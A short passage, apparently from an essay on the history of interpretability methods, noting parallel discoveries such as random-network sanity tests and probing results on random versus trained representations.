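Other similarities, such as Jørgensen and Hansen's apparent rediscovery of part of network dissection, have no such personal link. Language researchers also developed their own version of the test with random networks. In 2018 and 2019, they found that some probes seemed to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones. Heap and colleagues took their 2025 test from the work on heat maps, but language researchers had had a similar warning for just as long.
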